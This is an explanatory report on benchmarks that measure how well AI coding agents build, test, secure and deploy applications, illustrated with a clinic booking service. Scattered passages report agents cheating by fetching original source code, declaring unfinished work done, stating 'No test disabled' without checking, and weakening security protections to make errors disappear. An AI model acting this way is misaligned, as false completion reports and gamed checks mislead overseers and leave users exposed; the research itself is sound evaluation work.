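Adding more agents has limited benefit. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026), which used the old grading, let a lead agent divide the building among up to five helpers. At medium effort, a team of GPT-6 Sol agents scored 84.9%, against 77.6% for a single agent, and cost $3.07 per application instead of $1.22. A single agent at maximum effort did at least as well, scoring 89% for $4.82. For Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, a team took nearly three hours and cost $122 per application instead of about $24. The team scored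 3.4 points higher than the single agent, a difference that could easily have been chance. Dividing the work also creates more parts that have to fit together, and Claude's lead agent usually began by writing down how they would.

### Getting the program to start

Vibe Code Bench sets up the database and the credentials for the agent. Two other benchmarks leave more of that work to it.

In *ABC-Bench*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the server program, the part of an application that stores data and answers requests. For each task, they removed the code for one feature from an open-source program and asked the agent to restore it. In 92 of the 224 tasks, they also removed the setup files, so the agent had to work out which language version, packages and settings the program needed. The researchers then tried to start the resulting program in a fresh container and sent it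 requests.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 63.2% of the tasks. For the 92 tasks with setup, the researchers also scored the two stages separately:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the program to start in about 78% of attempts, and about 80% of those programs then worked.
- GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got it to start in fewer than half, but more than 80% of those programs then worked.

GPT-5 wrote the missing feature about as well as Claude did, but lost most of its points on programs that failed to start. The programs that did start may have been the easier ones, which would have inflated the second-stage scores somewhat. Still, a test that supplied a ready environment would have rated the three models about equal.

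*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build much bigger systems, the kind companies rent to other companies over the web. Each of the 30 tasks comes with a requirements document, averaging about 4,363 lines, and the tasks together use eight programming languages and six kinds of database. The 5,370 checks build on one another, so if sign-in doesn't work in an agent's application, for instance, the grader skips the checks that require a signed-in user. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18.1%, the highest of eight models tested in the same harness.

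Over 95% of the failures on SaaSBench occurred before the agents reached the deeper business rules. Agents often declared the work finished while the foundations were still incomplete, or got stuck repeatedly trying to fix the same error. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can write those rules, such as the ones for calculating an invoice.

### Getting the behaviour exactly right

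Starting is less of a problem in the remaining two benchmarks, which ask the agent to reproduce a program that already exists.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a finished program that they could run but not read, along with its manual. The agents had to write new source code that behaves identically. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a database used in many phones and browsers, and FFmpeg, which converts video. None of the nine models tested fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

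The agents had no internet access in the main experiment. When the researchers allowed it in a side experiment but still forbade cheating, a panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the runs by the three stronger models as cheating, mostly for looking up the original source code.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a revised set of 50 such tasks, meant to be fairer and harder to game. It describes the work as guessing how the reference program behaves, building a version, comparing the two and revising. In the original study, four of the leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions trying out the reference program. This is similar to questioning the clinic's manager, although a manager, unlike the program, may not answer or may forget an exception.

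*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on twelve commercial web products, including the booking site Calendly and the online-shop builder Shopify. The agent starts with an empty folder and a detailed specification. Half the score comes from requests sent directly to the finished program, and half from an agent that uses it through a browser. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the eight models, at 74%.

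Scores on the two kinds of checks can differ widely. GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, which keeps track of a company's customers, passed about 85% of the direct checks but only about 14% of the browser checks. Much of the program worked, but users couldn't reach it from the screen. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes made the opposite mistake, building pages that appeared to complete an action but changed nothing in the database or changed the wrong thing.

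Each product also has one deliberately difficult part. For Calendly, it is offering the right times without double-booking, which is also what the clinic needs. A simple program checks whether ten o'clock is free and, if it is, records the booking. Even if both steps work correctly, two patients who press the button at the same moment can get the same appointment, because the program may check ten o'clock for both of them before recording either booking. The usual fix is a database rule that rejects a second booking for the same slot. In 16 of 24 copies of Calendly, two people could book the same time. In 18 of 24, the program offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward.

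Chauhan and colleagues report that the Calendly copies passed 84% of the tests of basic functions and 33% of the scheduling tests. For Shopify, where two customers may compete for the last item in stock, the figures are 72% and 8%. These comparisons exaggerate the gap a little because they use the groups of tests that models handled best and worst. The figures are also averages that include weak models. GPT-5.5 failed 19% of the combined checks for simultaneous requests, time and invalid input, while GLM-5.2 failed 73%.

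### Why one benchmark gives 84% and another zero

| Benchmark | What the agent must produce | What the score counts | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench | A web application from one page of text | Average share of tests passed | 83.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| SWE-Marathon-Ext | A copy of a commercial web product | Average share of checks passed | 74%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ABC-Bench | A missing feature, sometimes with the setup | Tasks solved | 63.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
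| SaaSBench | A large business system | Score on a chain of dependent checks | 18.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 (OpenHands harness) |
| ProgramBench | An exact copy of an existing program | Programs that pass every test | 0%, all nine models |

Differences in the third column explain much of the spread. The typical program in ProgramBench has 770 tests, and the agent must pass them all. Even an agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would reproduce such a program less than half the time. Vibe Code Bench is strict within each test but gives credit for every test passed, so an application with one broken feature can still score 90%.

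The benchmarks also tested different generations of models. ABC-Bench used models from 2025, and the newest ones in SaaSBench and ProgramBench date from spring 2026, so none of the three results fairly measures what Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do. The results are more useful for showing where builds fail.

The harness also affects scores. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5 solved about half the tasks in the OpenHands harness and fewer than 20% in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal one. ProgramBench used mini-SWE-agent throughout, and GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls per program, out of a permitted 1,000 steps. Sixteen steps are too few to rewrite a program like SQLite, so at least for that model, the score of zero is partly due to stopping early.

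Size and unfamiliarity probably explain most of what is left after allowing for all this. A one-page application built with prescribed tools resembles thousands of others that a model has seen. The clinic's service is about that size, but its difficulties are the payments, text messages and double bookings, and the average score is a poor guide to how well a model would handle those.

### Adding to it later

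The clinic will want changes. A month after the service starts, somebody asks for a waiting list, so that a cancelled appointment goes to the next patient. The agent must add to code that an AI wrote and nobody at the clinic has read.

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor et al., 2026) compared adding features to an existing application with building one from scratch, using 15 applications based on real requests from customers of Replit, which sells a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 46% of its results completely right on the first try. Adding a feature was easier than building from scratch when the agent worked on a sound reference version of the application. But when agents had to extend their own earlier code, seven of the nine models did worse, and complete failures became much more common.

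Some of that is because faults in the first version remain in the second. The structure of the code may matter as well. In ProgramBench, models tended to put everything in a single file, with longer functions than human programmers write. Such a program can pass every test at delivery and still be hard to change, because adding a feature like a waiting list affects bookings, messages and deposits at once. Snorkel AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI, argues that benchmarks with only one round miss this problem because the agent never has to build on its own design.

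*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea much further, with up to 100 rounds of change requests. The agent first builds a small server program that stores records such as users and orders. Each round then combines five changes, such as adding a new type of record or renaming a field. The instructions contain everything the agent needs, and the run ends at the first round in which any test fails.

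The researchers tried seven open-weight models, whose files anybody can download, in six harnesses. The best combination got through an average of 6.2 rounds, counting the first version as one. If the chance of success were the same in every round, that would correspond to about 86% per round. That rate is respectable for a single request, but it would give an agent almost no chance of getting through all 100 rounds. To have even odds of doing so, an agent would need about 99.3% per round.

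Results were much better when the agent could see which tests had failed and try again, up to twice per round. Some combinations then lasted up to twelve times as long. This is better evidence for the value of testing than the correlation in Vibe Code Bench, because the researchers gave the same models the same tasks with and without the test results. But those tests came from a program that already had the right answers. The clinic's agent would have to write its own tests, and if it is wrong about the waiting list, its tests will probably be wrong in the same way.

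Vals AI has a companion benchmark for this kind of work, Vibe Code Bench 1-100. The company internally called the original test "zero to one" because the agent starts with nothing. In November 2025, Krishnan described "1 to 100" as a possible next step that would start with correctly built applications and test whether models can add further specifications given as feedback over several turns. The benchmark presumably follows that plan. Vibe Code Bench 1-100 already required every substep to succeed before the November regrading applied the same rule to the original test.

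The newest results on extension are in *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark from Replit, which uses it to choose models for its own product. Nine models built 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, about 14 per product. A browser agent judged each product only at the end, using 544 test plans in all, about 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. No open-weight model delivered a fully working product.

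The two figures are consistent. If each of 32 plans had an independent 98% chance of passing, about 52% of builds would pass them all. The actual figure can be higher because failures tend to cluster in the same builds. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half.

A build that fails one plan in 32 may have a minor fault, such as a search box that ignores capital letters, or a serious one, such as keeping the deposits of patients who cancelled in time. Under Catasta's strict score, both builds fail, and both would look finished from the outside.

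## Checking that the program does what was asked

Suppose the clinic's manager has decided that patients who cancel more than 24 hours ahead should get their deposit back. Nobody at the clinic would notice a fault in how the program handles deposits by glancing at the screen, so someone has to test for it. A check can show more about this rule the closer it comes to a real patient cancelling and receiving the refund.

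The quickest check is to start the program. If the sign-in page loads and no errors appear, the code runs, but something the user asked for, such as a refund rule, might still be missing.

A unit test checks one small piece of the code. It might pass a cancellation made 30 hours before the appointment to the function that decides about deposits, and compare the result with the one the tester expects. An agent can run hundreds of these tests in seconds. But a unit test can pass even if the rest of the program never calls the function.

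A system test checks the whole running program from the outside. The tester texts a cancellation from a spare phone, then checks that the slot is free in the calendar and that the refund appears in the payment company's records. The program's own database is less reliable, because it may list the deposit as refunded even if the payment company rejected the request.

In an acceptance test, someone who understands the need tries the program and decides whether the program meets it. This is the only check that compares the program with what the clinic wants rather than with a written version of it. It is slow, and it doesn't replace the other checks. A receptionist would probably never think to try a booking in the hour that is skipped when the clocks go forward, but a unit test can cover that case in a few lines.

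### Tests that share the builder's mistake

Agents usually write their own tests. For the clinic's rule, an agent might write this one in Python:

```python
def test_late_cancellation():
    visit = book("Ana", "Tuesday 10:00", deposit=20)
    cancel(visit, "Tuesday 08:00")
    assert visit.deposit == "kept"
```

When the same builder writes a program and its tests, both can contain the same mistaken assumption. Suppose a clinic manager wants patients to pay for wasting the doctor's time, so the builder writes a booking program that keeps the deposit when a visit is cancelled late. The builder's test books a visit, cancels it two hours beforehand and checks that the program has kept the deposit. The program passes. Then the doctor calls in sick, reception cancels the whole morning, and the program keeps the deposits of fourteen patients who hadn't wasted the doctor's time. The builder had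 assumed that only patients cancel, and fifty more tests by the same builder would probably contain the same assumption.

To catch this, the expected answers have to come from someone other than the builder. The builder can load last year's bookings and cancellations into a test copy, let the program decide what to do with each deposit, and list every decision that differs from reception's deposit book. If a doctor was ill one day, the list would show a cluster of refunds that reception made and the program refused. The manager then decides, for each case, whether the program or the receptionist was wrong. This check can't reveal problems in situations that didn't come up last year, but it doesn't depend on the builder's understanding of the rule.

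A passing test does not always show that a change did what was asked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster and that projects had merged, or accepted into their shared code. For 17 of 28 such changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they were no evidence of a speed-up. Some of those tests may have had another purpose, such as confirming that the faster program still gave the same answers. When the researchers measured 30 merged changes themselves, nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

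*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition that runs the agent's tests on the original, unrepaired program and requires them to fail there. This simple check would expose an empty test, but it wouldn't have helped the clinic, because the test about Ana fails before anybody writes the deposit rule and passes afterwards, as it should.

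A program can also pass every test that runs because a failing test has been switched off. In one exercise from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a scripted colleague had switched off a test that failed because of a real bug. The project's history showed 12 passes and one failure, then a small change described as "isolated diagnostics", then 12 passes. The model read that history twice, ran the tests, saw 12 passes and agreed to merge the code. It never opened the file that had switched off the test, but it wrote "No test disabled" in the note it tried to submit.

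Tests also go out of date. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), the tests that agents add resemble those developers write in the same project, but agents update or delete existing tests less often than developers do. If the clinic moves to 48 hours' notice, an old test that checks for 24 hours' notice will fail even when the program is correct, and an agent that treats the test as correct may change the program back.

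### What maintainers would accept

In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, developers called maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to merge. Researchers can compare the maintainers' judgement with test results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made this comparison twice.

In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it never saw, on 38% of attempts (give or take 19 percentage points). METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none fit to merge as it stood.

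Eleven of those 15 had also failed the tests, so the test results and the reviewers' judgments differed on only four changes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still got the main function wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. METR points out that both projects are mature and have strict standards. A clinic might not care about some of these faults. The agent was also basic and had little tuning.

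The second study is stronger because the projects' own maintainers judged the code. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI contributions. These addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from such projects, with solutions graded by tests. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

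The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so maintainers often disagree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted counts as 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with tests.

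The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. A fair number of their objections concerned function, in changes that had passed the tests, so the result matters even to a client who only wants a working program. Among the Anthropic models, Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had more changes rejected for quality alone, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality.

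The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR's estimates of how long a task could take a human before Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell to half. The estimate was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These figures are shaky because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate.

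METR notes that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to the review, whereas human contributors normally read the comments and try again. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems.

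Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI, discussing flaws in coding benchmarks, notes that developers write tests to check a particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 issues.

METR does not seem to have repeated the study with newer models. The closest equivalent is FrontierCode. Maintainers write its grading criteria in advance, and tests and language models apply them. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A solution scores zero if it breaks any rule a maintainer would insist on, and otherwise earns points for quality, so these figures are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. The tasks are deliberately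 hard, and Cognition sells a coding agent.

Some of the rules are meant to keep the code working when it is changed later. One task in the first version asked for a single function to print every warning. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, so a client would not notice the difference. But if somebody later redirected warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had classed this as a blocking fault.

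Records from actual projects are harder to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects had merged 41% of agents' performance fixes and 80% of people's. But *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 proposals read by hand, warns against judging agents by such outcomes. A project may reject good work for reasons unrelated to its quality, and a person may have repaired the work it accepts.

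Accepted code may still need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent contributions and found that their odds of being fixed later were 1.62 times those of human contributions to the same projects. The agent that made the original contribution also wrote about 70% of the fixes. At the time of merging, little distinguished the contributions that would need fixing from the rest.

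### What a testing loop adds

Agents that opened their own applications more often also scored higher on Vibe Code Bench. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of testing in an experiment based on test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code and then work on the code until it passes.

Their system starts the agent's web application and has a language model try each test in a browser. When a test fails, the system sends the agent a report of what the tester did and what it saw, for example that the sign-in form had no submit button. The researchers compared four protocols:

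- The agent builds the application without any means of running the tests.
- The agent builds the whole application, then goes through up to five rounds of testing and repair.
- The agent builds one feature at a time, with up to five attempts at each, and the system also reruns the tests for earlier features.
- The agent has the testing tools and decides when to use them.

They tried each protocol with five combinations of agent and model, on 20 applications drawn at random from a benchmark of 101. These are the average scores on the benchmark's tests:

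| Builder | No loop | Whole project | Feature by feature | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | 80.9% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 in OpenCode | 72.0% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 70.6% | 79.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5, with Sonnet as tester | 75.0% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

For the first three builders, the loop added between 15 and 24 percentage points. Qwen3.5 did not gain reliably from testing its own work. It often clicked on the wrong thing, mistook the result for a bug in the application, and tried to repair code that already worked. When Sonnet took over the testing and Qwen3.5 kept building, the share of abandoned features fell from 49% to 12% and the scores rose. This suggests that bad testing can be worse than no testing, although the gain was statistically clear only where the agent decided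 when to test.

The extra testing uses many tokens, the word fragments that companies charge for when people use their models. With Sonnet, testing the whole project added 15.5 points and used about 1.5 million extra tokens per application. Letting the agent decide added 23.7 points and used about 4 million. Repairs also broke things. With MiniMax-M3, the whole-project score fell between one round and the next in 14 of the 20 applications, so the best version is worth keeping instead of the last.

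The tests in the loop, however, were reworded versions of the human-written tests that decided the final score. The agents without a loop could read the same tests, so the comparison is fair, but it measures the value of running correct tests, not tests an agent has written itself. Liang and colleagues separately found that a model's own tests covered about 89% of the human-written ones across all 101 tasks. The gaps included confirmation messages, notifications and whether changes were still there later, which are some of the most important things to test for a clinic that takes deposits by text message.

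A person is meant to review the tests before building begins. Three developers who tried this had nothing more to do after the review, whereas without the loop they spent 4.7 minutes of a 15-minute session finding and explaining faults. The clinic's manager could do the same review without reading any code, and would have a good chance of noticing the line "reception cancels, patient loses deposit".

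### What a patient must not be able to do

All of these tests check whether the program does what it should, but security depends on whether it also does things it shouldn't. For example, a test that signs in as Ana and confirms that she can see her appointment would still pass if every other patient, or a stranger, could see it too.

The benchmark *BaxBench* contains 28 server programs for agents to write, in 14 software frameworks. It runs ordinary tests on each program to check that it works, then attacks it to check that it is secure. *BaxBench* reports that in the original experiments, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. Results have since improved. In three runs published in October 2026 in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, attacks succeeded against 22 of 68 programs when the instructions didn't mention security, and against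 9 of 59 when they included security advice matched to the tests.

Later benchmarks use flaws from real software. SusVibes has 186 tasks in which an agent adds a security-sensitive feature to an existing project, according to *SecureVibe* (2026). For the newest and broadest, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues removed the code around each of 150 known vulnerabilities and asked agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program.

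Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1% of them. Every task was set at a point where developers had already made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured the harder cases, so this result doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model's ordinary code is unsafe. The models sometimes reproduced the original code from memory, including its flaw.

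Ordinary tests can miss serious security flaws, as one attempt by Kimi K3 shows. The model had to rebuild a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 207 lines, tested them, fixed a fault with damaged archives and finished with 33 passing checks. Its code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a standard tool in its default mode. That mode lets whoever made the file choose what kinds of object the program creates, which an attacker can use to take control. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool's safe mode.

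Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working, secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2% and hardly affected how often its code worked. Two of the other three models also improved by 15 points or more. But the sentence did little to prevent flaws that reveal private information, which almost no attempt had avoided in the main experiment. A competent programmer knows to use the safe mode without knowing anything about the client, but the clinic has to decide whether a mother may see her sixteen-year-old's appointments, so the builder has to ask.

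Applications that people have already put online have the same weaknesses. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They audited 200 that were live on the web, using AI agents to find possible flaws and two people to confirm each one. They found at least one flaw in 182, and rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. The study had no matching sample of human-written applications, so it can't show that AI did worse than the same owners would have done by hand.

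In one application, the sign-in code looked up the user's email address but never checked a password. A comment in the code noted that the check would be added later, followed by "For now, just log them in." Anyone who knew a user's email address could sign in as that user, yet every test with a genuine user would have passed.

Another of the live applications, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not properly control who could request that information. An official vulnerability record from 2025 describes a similar problem in sites built with Lovable, a service that makes applications from written descriptions. The access rules on their databases were so weak that strangers could reach users' data without signing in.

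About 8% of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found arose when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening the protection that caused it. For example, when a sign-in service kept failing, one agent added a second way to sign in, with a fixed password written into the code. The same could happen in a testing loop whenever a protection makes a test fail. The clinic therefore needs some tests that pass only if the program refuses a request, for example when Ana asks for another patient's appointment or when someone who hasn't signed in asks for the list of deposits.

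## Putting the program live

When the clinic's service has passed its tests, it still runs only on the machine where the agent built it. Moving it to a host, where patients can reach it, takes roughly these steps:

1. Package the program. The agent writes a recipe for each container, and Docker follows it to make an image, a file from which any suitable computer can start identical containers.
2. Start the parts together. A settings file lists what has to run: the pages, the database and the hourly job that sends reminders.
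3. Connect them. The program needs the database's address and password, and nobody should be able to read the password in the project's files.
4. Prove that they are healthy. A part can start and still not work.
5. Expose the service to users. The pages get a public web address, while the database stays closed to the outside.
6. Watch it. The service counts its requests and errors, and a person gets a message when, say, no reminder has gone out all day.

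Much of putting a program live is orchestration, which means starting containers, connecting them, restarting any that fail and replacing old versions with new ones. Docker Compose does a simple version of this on one computer, and Kubernetes can do it across thousands. The agent writes the configuration files for these programs.

### A program that never finishes starting

A health check is a request that the orchestration software sends to a program every few seconds to find out whether it is working. If a program fails its readiness check, Kubernetes sends it no visitors until it passes again. Kubernetes restarts a program that repeatedly fails its liveness check.

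Suppose the clinic's program needs 40 seconds to load the calendar. The agent copies a common setting that runs a liveness check every ten seconds and restarts the program after three failures. The checks at 10, 20 and 30 seconds fail, so Kubernetes restarts the program ten seconds before it would have been ready, and repeats this indefinitely. The code has no fault, and the program starts every time on the agent's own machine, where no liveness checks run.

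A check can also be too easy to pass. If the program's health page always returns "OK", Kubernetes will keep sending patients' requests to the program while the database is down. A better health page would query the database before returning "OK".

### Rebuilding the system from its files

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well AI models do this work. In each of the benchmark's 136 tasks, the application code is finished and the agent has to write or repair the files that deploy it. The agent prepares a single image in 37 tasks, works with Compose in 43, and works with Kubernetes in 56.

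The agent gets a ticket written as if by a customer's engineer and a specification of what the customer must be able to observe. One task is a stock system for a depot, with a service that the yard's tablets call, a parts catalogue and a monitor that counts requests. The service must report that it is ready only while it can serve the catalogue. A part added to the catalogue must still be there after the catalogue's container is replaced. A connection with the wrong password must fail. The agent decides how to meet these requirements, and in most tasks it has 40 tool calls.

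In what the researchers call replay grading, their software collects only the files that the task names and destroys everything else, including the system the agent left running. It then rebuilds the system from those files in a clean environment and runs hidden checks on the result. Suppose an agent notices that the database lacks a table and creates it by typing a command. The system now works, but no file contains the command, so the rebuilt system lacks the table. Computers in data centres fail too, so the clinic's service will one day have to start on a new one from whatever is in the files.

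The score for a task is:

s = 0.25(b + br + bre + brc)

Each letter is 1 if the rebuilt system passes every check of one kind, and otherwise 0:

- b is build. The files produce images that meet the stated limits.
- r is readiness. The containers start and stay up for a set period.
- e is behaviour. The service answers requests correctly, and alerts go off when the grader causes a fault but not otherwise.
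- c is conformance. The system keeps to the remaining rules, such as the number of copies to run, the size of the images and the ban on readable passwords.

A depot system might build, stay up and follow every rule, but lose each part as soon as a tablet has added it. Then b, r and c are 1 and e is 0, so the score is 0.25(1 + 1 + 0 + 1), or 0.75. The task still counts as unresolved, because only a score of 1 resolves it. If the containers kept restarting instead, r would be 0 and the score would be 0.25, however good the rest of the configuration was.

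Partial scores therefore show how far a deployment got, but they are easy to earn. As a baseline, the researchers submitted a tiny stand-in program that does little more than answer at the right address. It averaged 0.44 without resolving a single task, so the share of tasks resolved is the better measure.

In an early version of the benchmark, the specifications contained 58 of 61 hidden values word for word, and a script could solve the pilot tasks by copying the specification into the settings files. Ding and colleagues threw out those results, rewrote the specifications, and now reject any task that the script can solve.

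### Where deployments fail

Seven models tried every task once, in the same simple harness:

| Model | All tasks resolved | New configurations | Repairs | Typical tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 57.6% | 87.1% | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 50.0% | 88.6% | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 42.4% | 88.6% | 30 |
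| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 51.5% | 74.3% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 36.4% | 68.6% | 37.5 |
| Average | 67.1% | 51.3% | 82.0% | |

The differences near the top are too small to mean much. The models also failed on different tasks, and 92.6% of the tasks were resolved by at least one model.

Of the 952 attempts, 313 failed: 52 at build, 110 at readiness, 97 at behaviour and 54 at conformance. As the researchers had predicted, the most common failure was a system that built but didn't run. But the readiness checks came before the behaviour checks, so more attempts reached them. The failure rate was about 12% among the attempts that reached either set of checks, so getting a system to stay up and getting it to do the right thing seem to have been about equally hard.

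In 203 of the failures, the agent submitted the work before running out of calls or time. These are the more worrying failures, because a client would have received the deployment as finished work. Almost all the conformance failures were of this kind. The clinic's reception staff would never notice, for example, if the service worked perfectly but kept the database password in a readable file. In another 103 failures, the agent ran out of calls or time, so some of those attempts might have succeeded with a larger allowance.

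Every model did better at repairs than at new configurations. A repair task starts from a working configuration with a fault added by the researchers, so most of the files are already right and the symptoms give the agent somewhere to start. With no changes made, the repair tasks scored 0.418 on average and the new ones 0.004. The two groups also contain different tasks, so the 31-point gap doesn't exactly measure the value of a good starting point. Still, it suggests that it's safer to trust an agent to change the clinic's deployment than to create it. The ten tasks that all seven models failed were new configurations, and seven of them involved only one image.

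### An engineer, and a stronger model

Ding and colleagues also had a junior deployment engineer do 25 of the tasks by directing Claude Sonnet 5. The engineer resolved 23, while the same model working alone resolved 18. This is weak evidence for keeping a person involved, because there was only one engineer and nobody recorded how long the work took. The two approaches also had different results on only seven tasks, and the engineer resolved six of those. If the approaches were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

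The engineer also worked in Claude Code, while the model working by itself had a harness with four basic tools. Changing only the harness can change a score substantially, as it did for GPT-5 on ABC-Bench, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the engineer.

The main test left out the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it predates the models that now lead Vibe Code Bench. The researchers tried Claude Opus 5 separately in July on a selection of tasks, and it resolved the task in 14 of 15 valid attempts. In a sixteenth attempt, the connection to the model failed, but the files the model had written passed every check.

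These were older versions of the tasks, and no record survives of how the researchers chose the first twelve. But the twelve can't have been an easy set, because they included four of the ten tasks that all seven models later failed. Claude Opus 5 resolved all four. One of them was also the only task in the engineer's 25 that no model in the main test could do, so on that task, at least, a better model made up for the lack of a person.

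The attempt failed because the ticket's description of the grading didn't mention that the grader would fetch the finished image from a registry, an online store for images, before running it. Claude Opus 5's image built correctly, but the grader couldn't fetch it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed at the same point. The other six models got past it, as did the engineer, who tried the task separately. A builder at the clinic will face the same kind of problem whenever a host's instructions leave out a step.

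### Setting an alarm and watching a screen

Monitoring was the easiest part for the models, which resolved 73.1% of the monitoring tasks on average, compared with 67.1% for packaging and 65.2% for orchestration. Ding and colleagues had expected it to be the hardest, because an alert has to go off during a fault and stay silent the rest of the time.

An older benchmark, *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It has more than 700 tasks from Java and Go projects. In the monitoring tasks, the agent watched a running program with ordinary Linux commands, without seeing the code, and had to identify what was wrong, if anything. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet, got 20.56% right.

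Some of that gap must be due to the models, since Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, but the tasks also differ. In FDE-Bench the agent writes a rule, and ordinary software then does the monitoring. In DevOps-Gym the agent has to monitor the system itself, which it did badly. In 37% of the monitoring errors that Tang and colleagues classified, the agent checked once when it needed to keep checking. A program using 400 megabytes of memory may be healthy, but if it used 340 twenty minutes ago and 370 ten minutes ago, it has a leak, which a single check can't show. In another 26%, the agent answered before finishing the diagnosis, or without monitoring at all. Some agents also reported faults in healthy systems. The clinic would do better to have its agent write the alert about missing reminders than to have the agent watch for them itself.

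DevOps-Gym's build tasks test an earlier step. The agent has to repair a project that no longer compiles, for example because two packages conflict, or move a project from one build tool to another. Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet completed 51.85% of these tasks, and the same model in mini-SWE-agent completed 29.62%. Tang and colleagues attribute 37% of the build errors to missing knowledge of the tools and languages, and 23% to poor planning, such as fixing the first error and losing track of the rest.

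Other tasks combined all four stages: repairing the build, monitoring the running program to find a problem, fixing it and writing a test for it. No agent completed all four stages of any task. Agents usually failed at monitoring, although they sometimes fixed the fault after misdiagnosing it, because different problems can have similar causes in the code. These results are old, and there seem to be no public ones for current models.

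### An account, a card and a token

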